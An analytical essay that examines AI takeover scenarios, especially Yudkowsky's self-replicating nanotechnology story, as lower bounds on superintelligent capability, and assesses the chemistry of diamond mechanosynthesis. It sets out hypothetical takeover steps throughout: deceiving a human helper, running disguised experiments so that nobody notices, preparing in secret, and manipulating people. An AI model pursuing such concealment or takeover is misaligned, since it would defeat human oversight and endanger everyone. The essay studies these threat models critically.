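# Concrete AI takeover scenarios as lower bounds on superhuman capability

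## The takeover examples and where they came from

Many people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) think that a sufficiently capable AI system could kill or permanently overpower humanity. This raises the question of how a program could do so, since it has no hands and runs on chips that people make and supply with electricity. Some writers answer with a general argument about what intelligence has let humans do to other species. Others describe a specific method, usually microscopic machines or an engineered disease, and call it a lower bound, meaning that a real system of that kind would do at least this well, and probably better, by means no human has thought of.

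The best-known specific takeover method involves self-replicating nanotechnology. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has told versions of the story since at least 2006.

### Terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including science and strategy. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, defines it only as a mind much more intelligent than any human, while Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write of systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". The difference matters for takeover because a system that could out-think every individual scientist and general could still lose to eight billion people acting together, whereas a system more capable than all of humanity combined can beat humanity almost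 by definition. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* gives the usual account of how such a system might arise, in which people build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI, the machine improves its own design, and each improvement makes it better at improving itself, until it is far beyond any human.

A takeover happens when an AI system gains control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anybody dies. (Yudkowsky's story ends with everyone dead, but a permanent and bloodless loss of control would count too.)

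A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Credences should obey the conjunction rule, which is that A and B together are never more probable than A alone. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 40% chance that her bus will be late if it does rain. Her credence in "rain and a late bus" should then be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. In general,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

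and because the last factor is at most 1, the product is at most P(A). Even if rain made the bus late every single time, "rain and a late bus" would only draw level with "rain", at 30%. In the same way, "an AI takes over by means of nanotechnology" can be at most as probable as "an AI takes over", even if the longer sentence is easier to picture.

### Drexler's molecular nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's story uses molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and materials by placing molecules in exact positions. The idea is older than the story. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) describes ordinary manufacturing methods such as casting, milling and grinding as ways of pushing atoms around in "great thundering statistical herds". It also gives the standard example of what finer control could do, which is to rearrange the atoms in coal to make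 diamonds.

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made the idea famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the technical details in *Nanosystems* (1992), a revision of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, calls the first book the most famous and the second the best. In a conversation written up by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler described *Engines of Creation* as the less conservative of the two. It discussed the products of factories that earlier factories would have built, in a chain starting from present-day tools. *Nanosystems* made the narrower argument that certain manufacturing systems with a limited set of input materials are feasible in principle. It specifies programmable positioning of reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length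 of a bond between two carbon atoms.

Drexler calls this way of working "exploratory engineering". Hanson quotes Drexler's explanation that it studies "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaves aside what people will do and when. Drexler's precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out that rockets could leave the Earth long before anybody could build one that did. The idea of lower bounds in AI takeover stories comes from this method. An exploratory engineer picks a design simple enough to analyse and argues that physics permits at least what that design can do, without claiming that it is the best design or the one people will build.

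Drexler was also more careful about limits than his reputation suggests. *Engines of Creation* became associated with a "universal assembler", a machine that could make anything. Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* points out that the phrase appears only in a section heading in *Engines of Creation* and never in *Nanosystems*. It also quotes Drexler's statement that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Drexler repeated to Open Philanthropy that his proposal does not include a universal assembler.

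### How the story became one about AI

When futurists first considered AI and nanotechnology together, they saw AI as a remedy for the dangers of nanotechnology. They worried about "grey goo", runaway machines that copy themselves using whatever matter they can reach. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both argued that a friendly AI could defend against it, and that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AGI Nanny" to steward humanity through the arrival of dangerous technologies.

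By August 2006, Yudkowsky was describing an AI that invents the technology it uses. In Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the book chapter published two years later as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, an AI that thinks very fast learns to design proteins that do specified jobs. It orders custom molecules from commercial laboratories over the internet and gets someone to combine them, by payment or deception. The result is a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside. The AI uses it to build successively better machines, reaching self-replicating nanotechnology perhaps a week after solving the protein problem. Yudkowsky calls the goal "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the physical world at large scale and at the AI's own speed. He argues that nanotechnology suits this goal because its basic operations are quick and because atoms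 are a ready supply of precise parts from which it can copy itself.

Yudkowsky treats this scenario as a lower bound, though he doesn't use the phrase here. He stresses that it is just something he came up with, and that an AI running a million times faster than a human brain would do some 19,500 years of thinking in that one week and might well find a better way. He offers a couple of guesses at what that could be, then gives up, saying "I'm not that smart." He adds that an AI that found one path blocked would choose another. Shortly after telling this detailed story, he compares humans facing a superintelligence to wolves facing people with guns, and remarks that this comparison, which he considers the most apt available, "does not lend itself to making up detailed stories".

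Yudkowsky (2013) reuses the story in an argument about jobs, *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*. An imaginary questioner asks what will happen to poor people who own no shares in the corporations that own the superintelligences. Yudkowsky replies that the question assumes too tame a picture. "The concrete illustration I often use" is a superintelligence that looks for the fastest route to real-world power and doesn't bother with money. It takes the same early steps as in 2006, then goes through a second and a third stage of nanotechnology to reach "diamondoid molecular nanotechnology". (To chemists, diamondoids are cage-shaped hydrocarbons with the structure of diamond. Advocates of nanotechnology use the word more loosely for stiff, strongly bonded materials.) The illustration is meant to show that a system with that technology has no need to trade with anybody. In the essay, a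 badly built AI does use humans as a source of spare atoms, but killing them isn't a step in its plan.

Yudkowsky also writes here that such a superintelligence moves atoms into whatever structures it wants. This goes well beyond what Drexler claimed. *Nanosystems* argues that certain machines are possible in principle, and even if the whole argument is right, it gives no reason to believe in arbitrary control over matter.

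### Item 2 of "AGI Ruin"

The version that people now argue about is the nanotechnology story in item 2 of *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), published that June. Yudkowsky lists 43 reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the breadth of human ability, to kill everyone. He describes the text as a poorly organised list of individual rants, written after several failed attempts at something better.

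The item first claims that a system with high enough cognitive powers and some moderately good channel for affecting the world will not find it hard to "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". Yudkowsky's usual example is nanotechnology, which he chose because he thinks existing analysis has established "physically attainable lower bounds" on what it could do. He then gives what he calls "my lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone unless it wished not to. It opens with the same steps as the 2006 version: internet access, an order for custom molecules, a helper who doesn't know who is behind the request, and a first tiny factory that builds the real machinery. In the new ending, the machines are "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and common elements from the air, spread around the planet, hide inside human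 bodies and strike at a set time. Yudkowsky concludes that losing a conflict with such a system looks "at least as deadly" as everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second.

Yudkowsky's paragraph combines three "at least" claims in a few sentences. The first is that nanotechnology can do at least what the published analysis describes. The second is that a superintelligence could find a way of killing everyone at least as good as this one. The third is about how bad the outcome would be. A reader could accept any of these claims and reject the others.

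The word "independent" explains why he chose nanotechnology. An AI that killed everyone while it still relied on human-run power stations and chip factories would soon stop running. A plague or a nuclear war might kill the people, but it would not replace their labour. Machines that copy themselves using air and sunlight would do both, so the example also addresses the objection that an AI will always need us to keep its power running.

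In item 1, Yudkowsky argues that human ability sets no ceiling on AI. He cites AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Item 2 is meant to establish that a system above human ability could win outright. In item 3, he concludes that developers must get a dangerous system right on the "first critical try", because nobody will be left to learn from a mistake. If item 2 were false, and a hostile AI could do only limited damage before people shut it down, developers could try again. Item 3 also lists several kinds of system that would be dangerous enough for the argument. These include systems that build nanotechnology, systems that hack enough computers to build something smarter than themselves, and systems so good at managing people that they need only two-way contact with humans to be dangerous.

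Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology as a measure of difficulty. In item 11, "build nanotechnology" stands for tasks that an AI could not learn by trial and error because a million failed attempts would be too expensive. In item 6, he discusses what a friendly project would have to do to stop everyone else from building a lethal AI. His example is using nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't advocate this and calls it "a mild overestimate" of the power required. In both items he names a feat to indicate a rough level of capability, and neither feat should be read as a forecast.

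Readers have still taken the item 2 story as a forecast. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the blogger titotal's long investigation of whether the technology could work, introduces the story as the "lower bound" scenario. But it also presents the story as some people's answer to how an AI would destroy humanity if it wanted to be certain of succeeding, and it words that answer as a flat statement of what "the AI will" do. Yudkowsky's wording is partly responsible for this reading. The 2022 text has none of the 2006 draft's remarks about being only one man's idea, which leaves the phrase "lower-bound model" as the only hedge.

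### Other examples, and two questions

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives an older account of a takeover, in which an AI improves itself, prepares in secret and strikes only once it is strong enough to win. Two widely read stories from 2025 make engineered pathogens the decisive weapon: the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and the fictional chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares still defend the earlier idea of microscopic factories, arguing that algae are already solar-powered factories that copy themselves.

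Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* catalogues the ways AI could cause a global catastrophe and finds that different kinds dominate at different levels of AI capability. Some of the cases in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, a collection of passages from the literature, involve no secret weapon. In one, a pharmaceutical company automates its search for new compounds until keeping humans involved becomes impractical. Such cases illustrate how a system might come to do something its owners would hate, but not how it would win if the owners fought back. The nanotechnology and pathogen stories are meant to explain that.

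*For FAI: Is "Molecular Nanotechnology" putting our best foot forward?*, a June 2013 post on the web forum LessWrong, objected to the nanotechnology example. Its author, who had a background in materials science, doubted that intelligence alone would be enough to turn a few bottles of chemicals into a machine that can arrange atoms at will. The post also argued that AI and nanotechnology together are less probable than AI alone, yet writers seem to add nanotechnology to make the future sound more plausible. It had the opposite effect on this author, who warned that it would put off other physicists too. The author was nonetheless "fully convinced" that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by manipulating people, rigging elections and out-planning its opponents. One commenter replied that nanotechnology had only ever stood for "some powerful new technology", that there were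 a dozen candidates, and that the chance of at least one of them working was therefore pretty high.

That exchange contains the two questions that every example of this kind raises. The first is what we can conclude about a superintelligence's abilities, or about the likelihood of a takeover, from a description of one way an AI could defeat humanity, and how much of that conclusion still holds if the method turns out not to work. The second is how a detailed story changes the credence of its readers and its writer. A story that proves very little may still persuade many people, and a sound example may drive away the readers who know enough to check it.

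## What it means to call an example a lower bound

A lower bound on a quantity is a figure that the quantity cannot fall below. Somebody who counts 40 people leaving a theatre knows that at least 40 were inside, even if she doesn't know how many are still there. Some people who call the nanotechnology story a lower bound mean a bound on what a superintelligence could do, and others mean a bound on how likely a takeover is.

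### Capability and probability

A capability lower bound is the claim that a system can do at least as well as a given method would allow. Suppose a homeowner notices that a burglar could get in by breaking her kitchen window. An experienced burglar might prefer to pick the lock, or to ring the bell dressed as a meter reader. She doesn't need to know which method he would choose to conclude from the window that he can get in.

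A lower bound on probability is the claim that an outcome is at least as probable as one particular way of reaching it. If a homeowner thinks there is a 2% chance that somebody will break in through the window this year, then to be consistent she must put the chance of any burglary at 2% or more, because under the conjunction rule a burglary through the window can't be more probable than a burglary of any sort.

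A lower bound on capability can be very well supported even when the probability of a takeover is close to zero. For an AI takeover to happen, somebody has to build a system that is able to take over, and the system has to try. Item 2 of *AGI Ruin* concerns only ability. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere in the list that people will build such a system and fail to make it safe.

People often confuse three other kinds of claim with these two. A possibility proof shows that physics permits something, but not who will build it or when. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. An upper bound is a claim that no system could do better than some limit.

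| Claim | Applied to nanotechnology | What would make it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility proof | Physics permits machines that copy themselves using air and sunlight | A physical reason why no such machine could work |
| Capability lower bound | A superintelligence could do at least as well as these machines would allow | A superintelligence that could manage neither this nor anything as effective |
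| Probability lower bound | A takeover is at least as likely as a takeover using these machines | Nothing, though any number attached to it could be wrong |
| Forecast | An AI will use these machines to kill everyone | The AI uses something else, or nobody dies |
| Upper bound | No AI could do better than these machines would allow | A better method |

Drexler distinguishes what is possible from what he forecasts. He thinks physics permits manufacturing with atomic precision, which could in principle do a great deal about carbon emissions. But the Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions*, an article about his work, advises against relying on it because "the time required to get from here to these technologies is unknown".

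A worried reader would most like to have an upper bound, but upper bounds are hard to find. Yudkowsky mentions one in item 1 of *AGI Ruin*. A bit of information that a learner couldn't already predict can eliminate at most half of the probability it has spread over the competing hypotheses. Any learner, however intelligent, therefore needs about 20 bits to single out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones (2 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly a million). Yudkowsky says such limits "seem very high", and he is right that 20 bits is very little data. A limit this generous offers no protection against a takeover, but it does matter to one premise of the argument below.

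### The five premises

Spelled out in full, the reasoning from a takeover method to a capability lower bound goes like this:

1. The method is physically possible.
2. The system could work out the method with the data, computing power and experiments available to it.
3. The system could carry the method out before anybody stopped it.
4. The method is enough for a takeover.
5. The system can also choose any better method.

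Therefore the system can do at least as well as the method would allow, which means that it can take over.

Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that the existing lower bounds on nanotechnology "are sufficient to carry the point". But the analysis behind them is Drexler's, and it addresses only premise 1. Chemists would have to judge whether it succeeds. Drexler's books do not try to show that a newly built mind could design these machines from the existing scientific literature, or build them in secret. For that, Yudkowsky relies on general claims about how much intelligence can achieve and a few sentences describing the steps. So he uses "lower bound" fairly precisely for the physics, but much more loosely for how an AI would kill everyone.

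People with laboratory experience tend to stop agreeing at premise 2. A designer who needs to know how fast two molecules react must either calculate the answer from known physics or measure it, and many such quantities are very hard to calculate. A system also can't extract facts from its data that the data don't determine. Someone who has spent years getting an experiment to work may expect it to take years no matter who does the thinking. The usual reply is that today's simulation methods are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could calculate. Yudkowsky adds that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

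The reply about simulation may be correct, but it undermines the reason for giving a specific example, which was to spare the reader from having to trust in methods that nobody has thought of. If premise 2 depends on the system discovering some unknown way to calculate chemistry, the reader still has to trust in an unknown method, but at an earlier step.

Premises 2 and 3 are also in tension. Experiments make it more likely that the system can work out the method, but they take time, need equipment and may alert people. Yudkowsky makes a version of this point in item 11 of *AGI Ruin*, when discussing how developers might train an AI to destroy the world's GPUs. He says they won't get a thousand failed tries "because people will notice". A hostile AI has the same problem. If its first batch of molecular machines falls apart, it has to order more, and each order could lead someone to ask questions.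 It can reduce the risk by disguising its experiments as ordinary research or working where nobody is looking. Still, a reader who grants premise 2 because the system could run plenty of experiments should also ask whether it could run that many before anyone stopped it.

A method can be deadly and still fail premise 4. *A TAI which kills all humans might* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI), a post from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, discusses Yudkowsky's scenario in which everybody falls over dead in the same second. It points out that making the other side lose a conflict isn't the same as winning it, because both sides can lose. If everyone died tomorrow in a society like ours, the AI would probably not survive either, which is why Yudkowsky's machines have to copy themselves. To satisfy premise 4, his example needs technology that can both kill everyone and replace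 the economy the AI depends on.

### The hidden premise about judgement

Premise 5 looks like the safest of the five, because giving an agent extra options can't remove the ones it already had. A system with one winning method and a thousand other ideas still has a winning method. But people usually draw a conclusion about what would happen if the system tried, which also depends on the system judging its options correctly. An AI might have a plan that would work, wrongly believe it had found a better one, try the second plan and get shut down.

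*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, calls an agent "instrumentally efficient" relative to you if its strategy always achieves at least as much, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Its example is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow plan X, but you can think of a plan Y that should produce more paperclips. If the AI is efficient, you should expect it not to follow X. If it does, either Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than it looks. You can't conclude that it will follow Y, since it may know of a still better plan. For the same reason, a lower bound on an AI's capability doesn't predict what the AI will do.

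The reasoning works best in chess. If a strong program is playing White and you can see that White has a forced checkmate in three moves, you can be confident that the program will win, whether by that line or by one you missed. The rules are fully known, you can check the forced mate, and the program judges the position far better than you do. Arbital says that an ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient relative to them. It adds that no known agent has this property outside very limited domains (perfect players of noughts and crosses are its clearest case), and that even chess programs are not yet so good that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. Corporations fall well short of this standard, since they make mistakes that outsiders can see and that go on for years.

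Even if premise 5 is false, the takeover argument can work with much less than efficiency. The system can make some errors that a human could detect, as long as it recognises a workable plan and doesn't abandon it for one that fails. According to one remark below the Arbital entry, efficiency is often stronger than the conclusion requires. According to another, discussions of AI usually concern systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, while efficiency across the board means being smarter in every way. This matters if the system's abilities are uneven, because a system that is brilliant at chemistry but has a poor understanding of how police forces work could design the machines correctly and then badly misjudge when to use them.

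The phrase "by its own preferences" also limits premise 5 to the claim that whatever the system does will serve its goals at least as well as our best idea would. The result could still be less deadly. A method the AI prefers might let it take over but leave people alive, because they are useful or because killing them isn't worth the effort. Yudkowsky's claim that losing to such a system looks "at least as deadly" as everyone dying at once therefore needs a further argument about what the system would want.

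### An example with numbers

Suppose a reader assigns the following credences to premises 1 to 4, for some particular system and method. The numbers are invented, and nobody should quote them as an estimate. She gives premise 1 a credence of 0.9. If premise 1 is true, she gives premise 2 a credence of 0.5. If both of those are true, she gives premise 3 a credence of 0.5, and if all three are true, she gives premise 4 a credence of 0.8. Her credence in all four together is

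0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.18.

She should therefore be at least 18% confident that this system could take over by some method. Premise 5 doesn't lower that figure, because extra options can't make an available method unavailable. To claim that the system would succeed if it tried, she also has to include a probability for its judgement. With an invented value of 0.9, the lower bound drops to about 0.16.

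The 0.18 is a lower bound on her credence that the system could take over, so her actual credence may be higher. She shouldn't be 82% confident that humanity could hold it off, because the other 82% covers every case in which this method fails, and in some of those cases the system has a different method that works. How much the alternatives add to her credence depends on how far they fail for the same reasons as this method.

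A lower bound on the probability of a takeover also has to include the probability that somebody builds the system and the probability that it tries to take over. If the reader puts these at 60% and 50% (again invented, and conditional in the same way), the bound is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.054, or a little over 5%.

Writers can raise the 0.18 by defining the system as more capable. If "superintelligence" means something that outperforms all of humanity combined, premises 2 and 3 become much easier to accept. But anyone is then less likely to build a system that meets the definition, which lowers the 0.6. Two people who define the term differently can therefore disagree sharply about whether "a superintelligence" could take over, yet expect the same future.

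The words "if premise 1 is true" also matter in this calculation because the premises are not independent. For example, a reader might think that only two kinds of system could get built, and that they are equally likely. The strong kind can certainly both work out the method and carry it out, and the weak kind can do neither. Taken on their own, premises 2 and 3 each have a credence of 0.5. The credence that both are true is also 0.5, not the 0.25 she would get by multiplying, because any system that satisfies premise 2 is strong and so satisfies premise 3 as well. A sceptic who lists many steps and multiplies a modest number for each can easily make this mistake and end up with a floor that is too low.

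Near-certainty requires extremely high credences in each premise. For four equal credences to multiply to 0.95, each has to be about 0.987. Yudkowsky writes as if disaster were close to certain. The preamble to *AGI Ruin* says that practically all of the difficulty lies in getting to "less than certainty of killing literally everyone". An example that gives a floor of 18% is consistent with that level of confidence, but it can't be the reason for it. The confidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a general argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some way to win. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, intended as a shorter and more basic case than Yudkowsky's list, makes such an argument. The first of its ten points is that general intelligence is very powerful, and that AI with a general ability to do science is likely to vastly outperform humans immediately or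 very quickly. If that is right, the reader's credences in premises 2 and 3 should be much higher for nearly any method, but those credences would rest mostly on the general claim, with the nanotechnology serving as an illustration.

### High floors and firm floors

Mathematicians also prove lower bounds by giving examples, which they call witnesses. Suppose we want to know how many queens fit on a chessboard without any attacking another. A diagram of one such arrangement with eight queens proves that the answer is at least eight. Anyone who knows the rules can check it in a minute, and no later discovery will overturn it. The diagram doesn't prove that nine queens won't fit, because that requires an argument covering every possible arrangement. Since the board has eight rows, two of the nine queens would have to share a row, and they would attack each other.

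A takeover scenario is offered as an example that establishes a lower bound, but nobody has fully checked that it works. Its author describes some of the steps and gives reasons for thinking that the rest could be filled in. This is like placing five queens on a chessboard and concluding from the space left that eight would fit without attacking each other. The conclusion may well be right, but it is a conjecture, and the lower bound is only as secure as that conjecture.

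Exploratory engineering comes somewhere in between. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler explains the method using the history of rockets. In the early 20th century, nobody had the skills or metalworking techniques to build large aerospace vehicles. But the physics of rocket propulsion was well understood, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure reasonably accurately, so those who studied the question were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit. They didn't need exact figures, because if an estimate of a metal's strength could be wrong by 20%, they could design a rocket that would still fly with metal 20% weaker. A lower bound of this kind is secure because the design includes a margin for error.

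Rockets are a favorable example because everybody now knows they worked. They also illustrate only premise 1. The early rocket engineers claimed that a vehicle could reach orbit. A claim that one clever newcomer could build it in a week without anyone noticing would have been much harder to defend.

Raising a lower bound usually makes it less certain. A more ambitious technology would give an AI more power, but there are more ways for it to turn out not to work. *Engines of Creation*, the less conservative of Drexler's two books, sets an ambitious lower bound. According to Open Philanthropy, it tried to estimate the boundary between what is likely to be possible and what isn't. Such an estimate can easily be too generous. A lower bound is more dependable if it rests on a technology well inside that boundary, where a mistake of ordinary size won't matter.

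A modest technology avoids this problem but often makes premise 4 harder to defend. Suppose the method is fraud and blackmail over the internet. People already do both, so premise 1 is hardly in doubt, and premise 2 isn't much of an obstacle either. Getting from there to control of the world is the hard part. With invented credences of 0.99, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the floor comes to about 5%, which is lower than the 18% for the more speculative method. *For FAI* expresses certainty that an AI could win by political means, which would put the last number far above 0.1. Choosing between the nanotechnology and fraud examples is in effect choosing whether to defend a mainly scientific premise or a mainly political one.

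All of these floors also depend on what people happen to have thought of. If Drexler had never written about nanotechnology, the best floor available to Yudkowsky might have been much lower, even though a superintelligence could have done the same things. The best method humans have described is unlikely to be the best one there is, and this is the strongest reason to take lower bounds seriously even when they are low. But it doesn't make any particular method more likely to work, or indicate how far a superintelligence's actual capability exceeds the floor.

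### "Burn all GPUs" as a bound from above

An example can also show that some quantity is no greater than a certain amount. Computer scientists do this all the time. Merge sort, a standard method for putting a list in order, never needs more than about 19 million comparisons to sort a list of a million items. So the number of comparisons that the task requires is at most 19 million. This is a lower bound on what people can achieve and an upper bound on the effort required. (Showing that no method can guarantee to do it with fewer than about 18.5 million takes an argument covering all possible methods, as with the nine queens.)

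Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" example, from item 6 of *AGI Ruin*, works in this second way. An AI that could burn all the GPUs could stop everybody else from building a lethal AI, so stopping them takes at most that much power. Yudkowsky calls the example "a mild overestimate" and explains that otherwise burning the GPUs would be the least demanding act that would work, and he would have to recommend it.

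The example appeared a year earlier, as "melt all GPUs", in a September 2021 dialogue between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than Yudkowsky about making AI safe. Yudkowsky said he had a different act in mind, which would be easier to do safely. He used the GPU example to convey roughly how much power that act would take and how far outside acceptable politics it would be.

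"Overestimate" and "mild" need different kinds of support. The example alone shows that the requirement is no higher than GPU-burning. To show that it isn't much lower, Yudkowsky has to rule out easier ways of doing the job, which no single example can do. He tries to in item 7, arguing that nobody has found a weak and safe act that would suffice, because none exists. His main reason is that it takes a lot of power to stop everyone in the world from building something. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about all the methods that people haven't thought of, and he is more confident about those than his critics are.

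Whether it is safer to underestimate or overestimate AI's powers also depends on what the example is for. A writer who wants to show that AI is dangerous should assume as little about its powers as possible, so that the argument still holds if AI turns out to be weaker than expected. An engineer who wants to build a safe AI should assume as much as possible. Yudkowsky (2008) calls absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption", because a design that would hurt people if it were all-powerful has something wrong with it. Someone who mistook that assumption for a prediction would conclude that AI will be able to do anything.

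The takeover stories can also be read as upper bounds on the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous. If self-copying nanotechnology is enough for a takeover, that level is no higher than the level needed to build it. The level could be much lower if there is an easier way to win, so a very difficult method such as nanotechnology gives little idea of how soon the danger begins. An easy method that worked would be much more alarming, because weaker, earlier systems could use it.

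## Diamondoid nanotechnology as the example

How plausible Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" sound depends on what "diamondoid" means. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* extends the word to carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and even sapphire, which contains no carbon. The site belongs to a loose network of researchers around Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle who took up Drexler's ideas in 2000. By that definition, glass arguably qualifies too, and diatoms, single-celled algae with glassy shells, would be diamondoid microbes that already exist. The claim worth testing is about diamond, or something very close to it, built by machines a few atoms at a time.

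The proposed method is mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by pushing atoms into place. A tool holds an atom or a small group of atoms, presses it against a chosen spot until a bond forms, and withdraws to be reloaded. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, people mix ingredients and the molecules collide at random until they react.

One tool working alone would be far too slow. Freitas has suggested that a tool might perform about one operation a second, and the Nanofactory Collaboration expects a microscopic medical robot to contain many billions of atoms. At two atoms per operation, a single tool would need about 16 years to place the first billion. The plan therefore depends on millions of tools working in parallel, and making that many would in practice require tools that can make more tools.

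The collaboration wanted to build a "nanofactory", a box that might fit on a desk. It would need electricity, cooling and simple fuels such as propane or acetylene, and the tools inside would probably work in an extremely good vacuum. Yudkowsky's machines, by contrast, operate in the open and run on sunlight and air. Even after building a working nanofactory, someone would still have to work out how to turn it into something that could survive in a raindrop.

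### Placing two carbon atoms

titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, looked closely at one of the network's papers to see how far the theory had got. David Mann, Freitas and colleagues published it in 2004, and Zyvex Labs' *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, a patent by Freitas, reproduces the results. The task was to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave it there.

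A chemical bond attaches the pair to the tool's tip. To place the pair, the tool has to bond it to the surface and then pull away, breaking the bond to the tip. In the simulated tools, the tip was a small diamond-like cage with two silicon or two germanium atoms at the corners that held the pair. Mann and colleagues hoped that these elements would release the pair more easily than carbon would.

Lowering the tool was easy. With germanium, the system's energy fell by 3.69 electronvolts (eV), roughly the energy of one carbon–carbon bond, when the pair of atoms touched the surface. Raising the tool and leaving the pair behind was harder. titotal puts the energy needed at about 5 eV, and the original figures imply 4.35 eV for germanium and 5.38 eV for silicon. An instrument can supply that much by pulling, but pulling the pair back off the surface takes only 3.69 eV with germanium and 3.53 eV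 with silicon. In both cases, the atoms therefore reach a lower energy if the tool takes the pair away again. Mann and colleagues concluded that their tools were better at removing pairs of atoms than at depositing them.

They then simulated each tool's withdrawal five times. The silicon tool failed every time. The germanium tool left the pair on the surface once, which the Zyvex Labs patent reports as a success rate of about 20%. Five runs can't establish a rate, since a true rate of 1% or 70% could plausibly give the same result. Each run also covered only a trillionth of a second. A real instrument would pull far more slowly, which would probably give the atoms more time to settle into the lower-energy outcome and make failure more likely.

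Accuracy was a further problem. At room temperature, the simulated germanium tip wobbled by about 0.046 nanometres, and an error of about 0.054 nanometres could put the pair in the wrong place. Freitas calls this only marginally adequate. titotal also reports that two loaded tips would tend to fuse if they met, but Mann and colleagues did not predict this. They did predict that loose tips would ruin one another by stripping hydrogen, so a factory would have to hold every loaded tip in place.

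Two years later, the network published a much better result in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*. Peng, Freitas, Merkle and colleagues (2006) found that the germanium tool works at up to 300 kelvin (about 27°C), while the silicon tool works at 80 kelvin but not at 300. They also simulated placing a second pair nearby and a third in the gap between the first two. Adding a crossbar to the tool's handle halved the wobble.

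titotal reads this paper as claiming that the germanium tool succeeds every time, and finds it odd that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy state. The suspicion is reasonable but not decisive. When a tool pulls on two bonds at once, the result depends on which one gives way first, and the final energies don't settle that. Only an experiment could, and when titotal wrote in 2023 no laboratory had left a pair of carbon atoms on diamond in this way.

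### Diamond in the laboratory

The Nanofactory Collaboration lists 25 publications from 2000 to 2013, some still in preparation. They include simulations, patents, design studies and an essay on economics, but no laboratory results. The most ambitious, Freitas and Merkle's *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008), proposes nine tools that could in theory build diamond and rebuild and reload one another.

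Only one experimental team joined the effort, that of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. He had come to know Freitas through a 2004 debate in which Moriarty was the sceptic. He thought even the simplest proposed reaction was nearly impossible in practice, but worth trying. His project began in 2008 with about $3 million over five years.

Moriarty told titotal that his group gave up on diamond after ten months, when it had produced a few blurred images of the surface and had not begun moving atoms. To work on a surface, an experimenter first has to see its atoms, using a microscope that scans it with a very sharp tip. The tip often loses its shape. On silicon, the experimenter can repair it by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so each repair means moving the tip to a piece of metal, restoring it there and moving it back. Clean, flat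 diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon needs little more than heating with an electric current. The group switched to silicon and did much better, eventually using a tip to flip atoms on the surface back and forth.

None of the simulations had predicted that the project would fail because the microscope tip was hard to maintain. titotal rightly emphasizes this, since an AI planning from published papers would also miss the problem unless someone had written it down. But Moriarty's experience is weak evidence about whether diamond mechanosynthesis is possible. One underfunded group tried for less than a year and was stopped by a practical difficulty that better equipment might remove.

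Mechanosynthesis works on silicon, at least for single atoms. The Zyvex Labs patent describes a 2003 experiment in which researchers in Osaka pressed a microscope's silicon tip onto a silicon surface, pulled out one chosen atom and pushed an atom back into the hole, using only mechanical force. A factory would need to do far more than this. Moriarty pointed out to titotal that, 33 years after IBM researchers first arranged individual atoms into letters, nobody had used such a microscope to assemble even a crude three-dimensional object.

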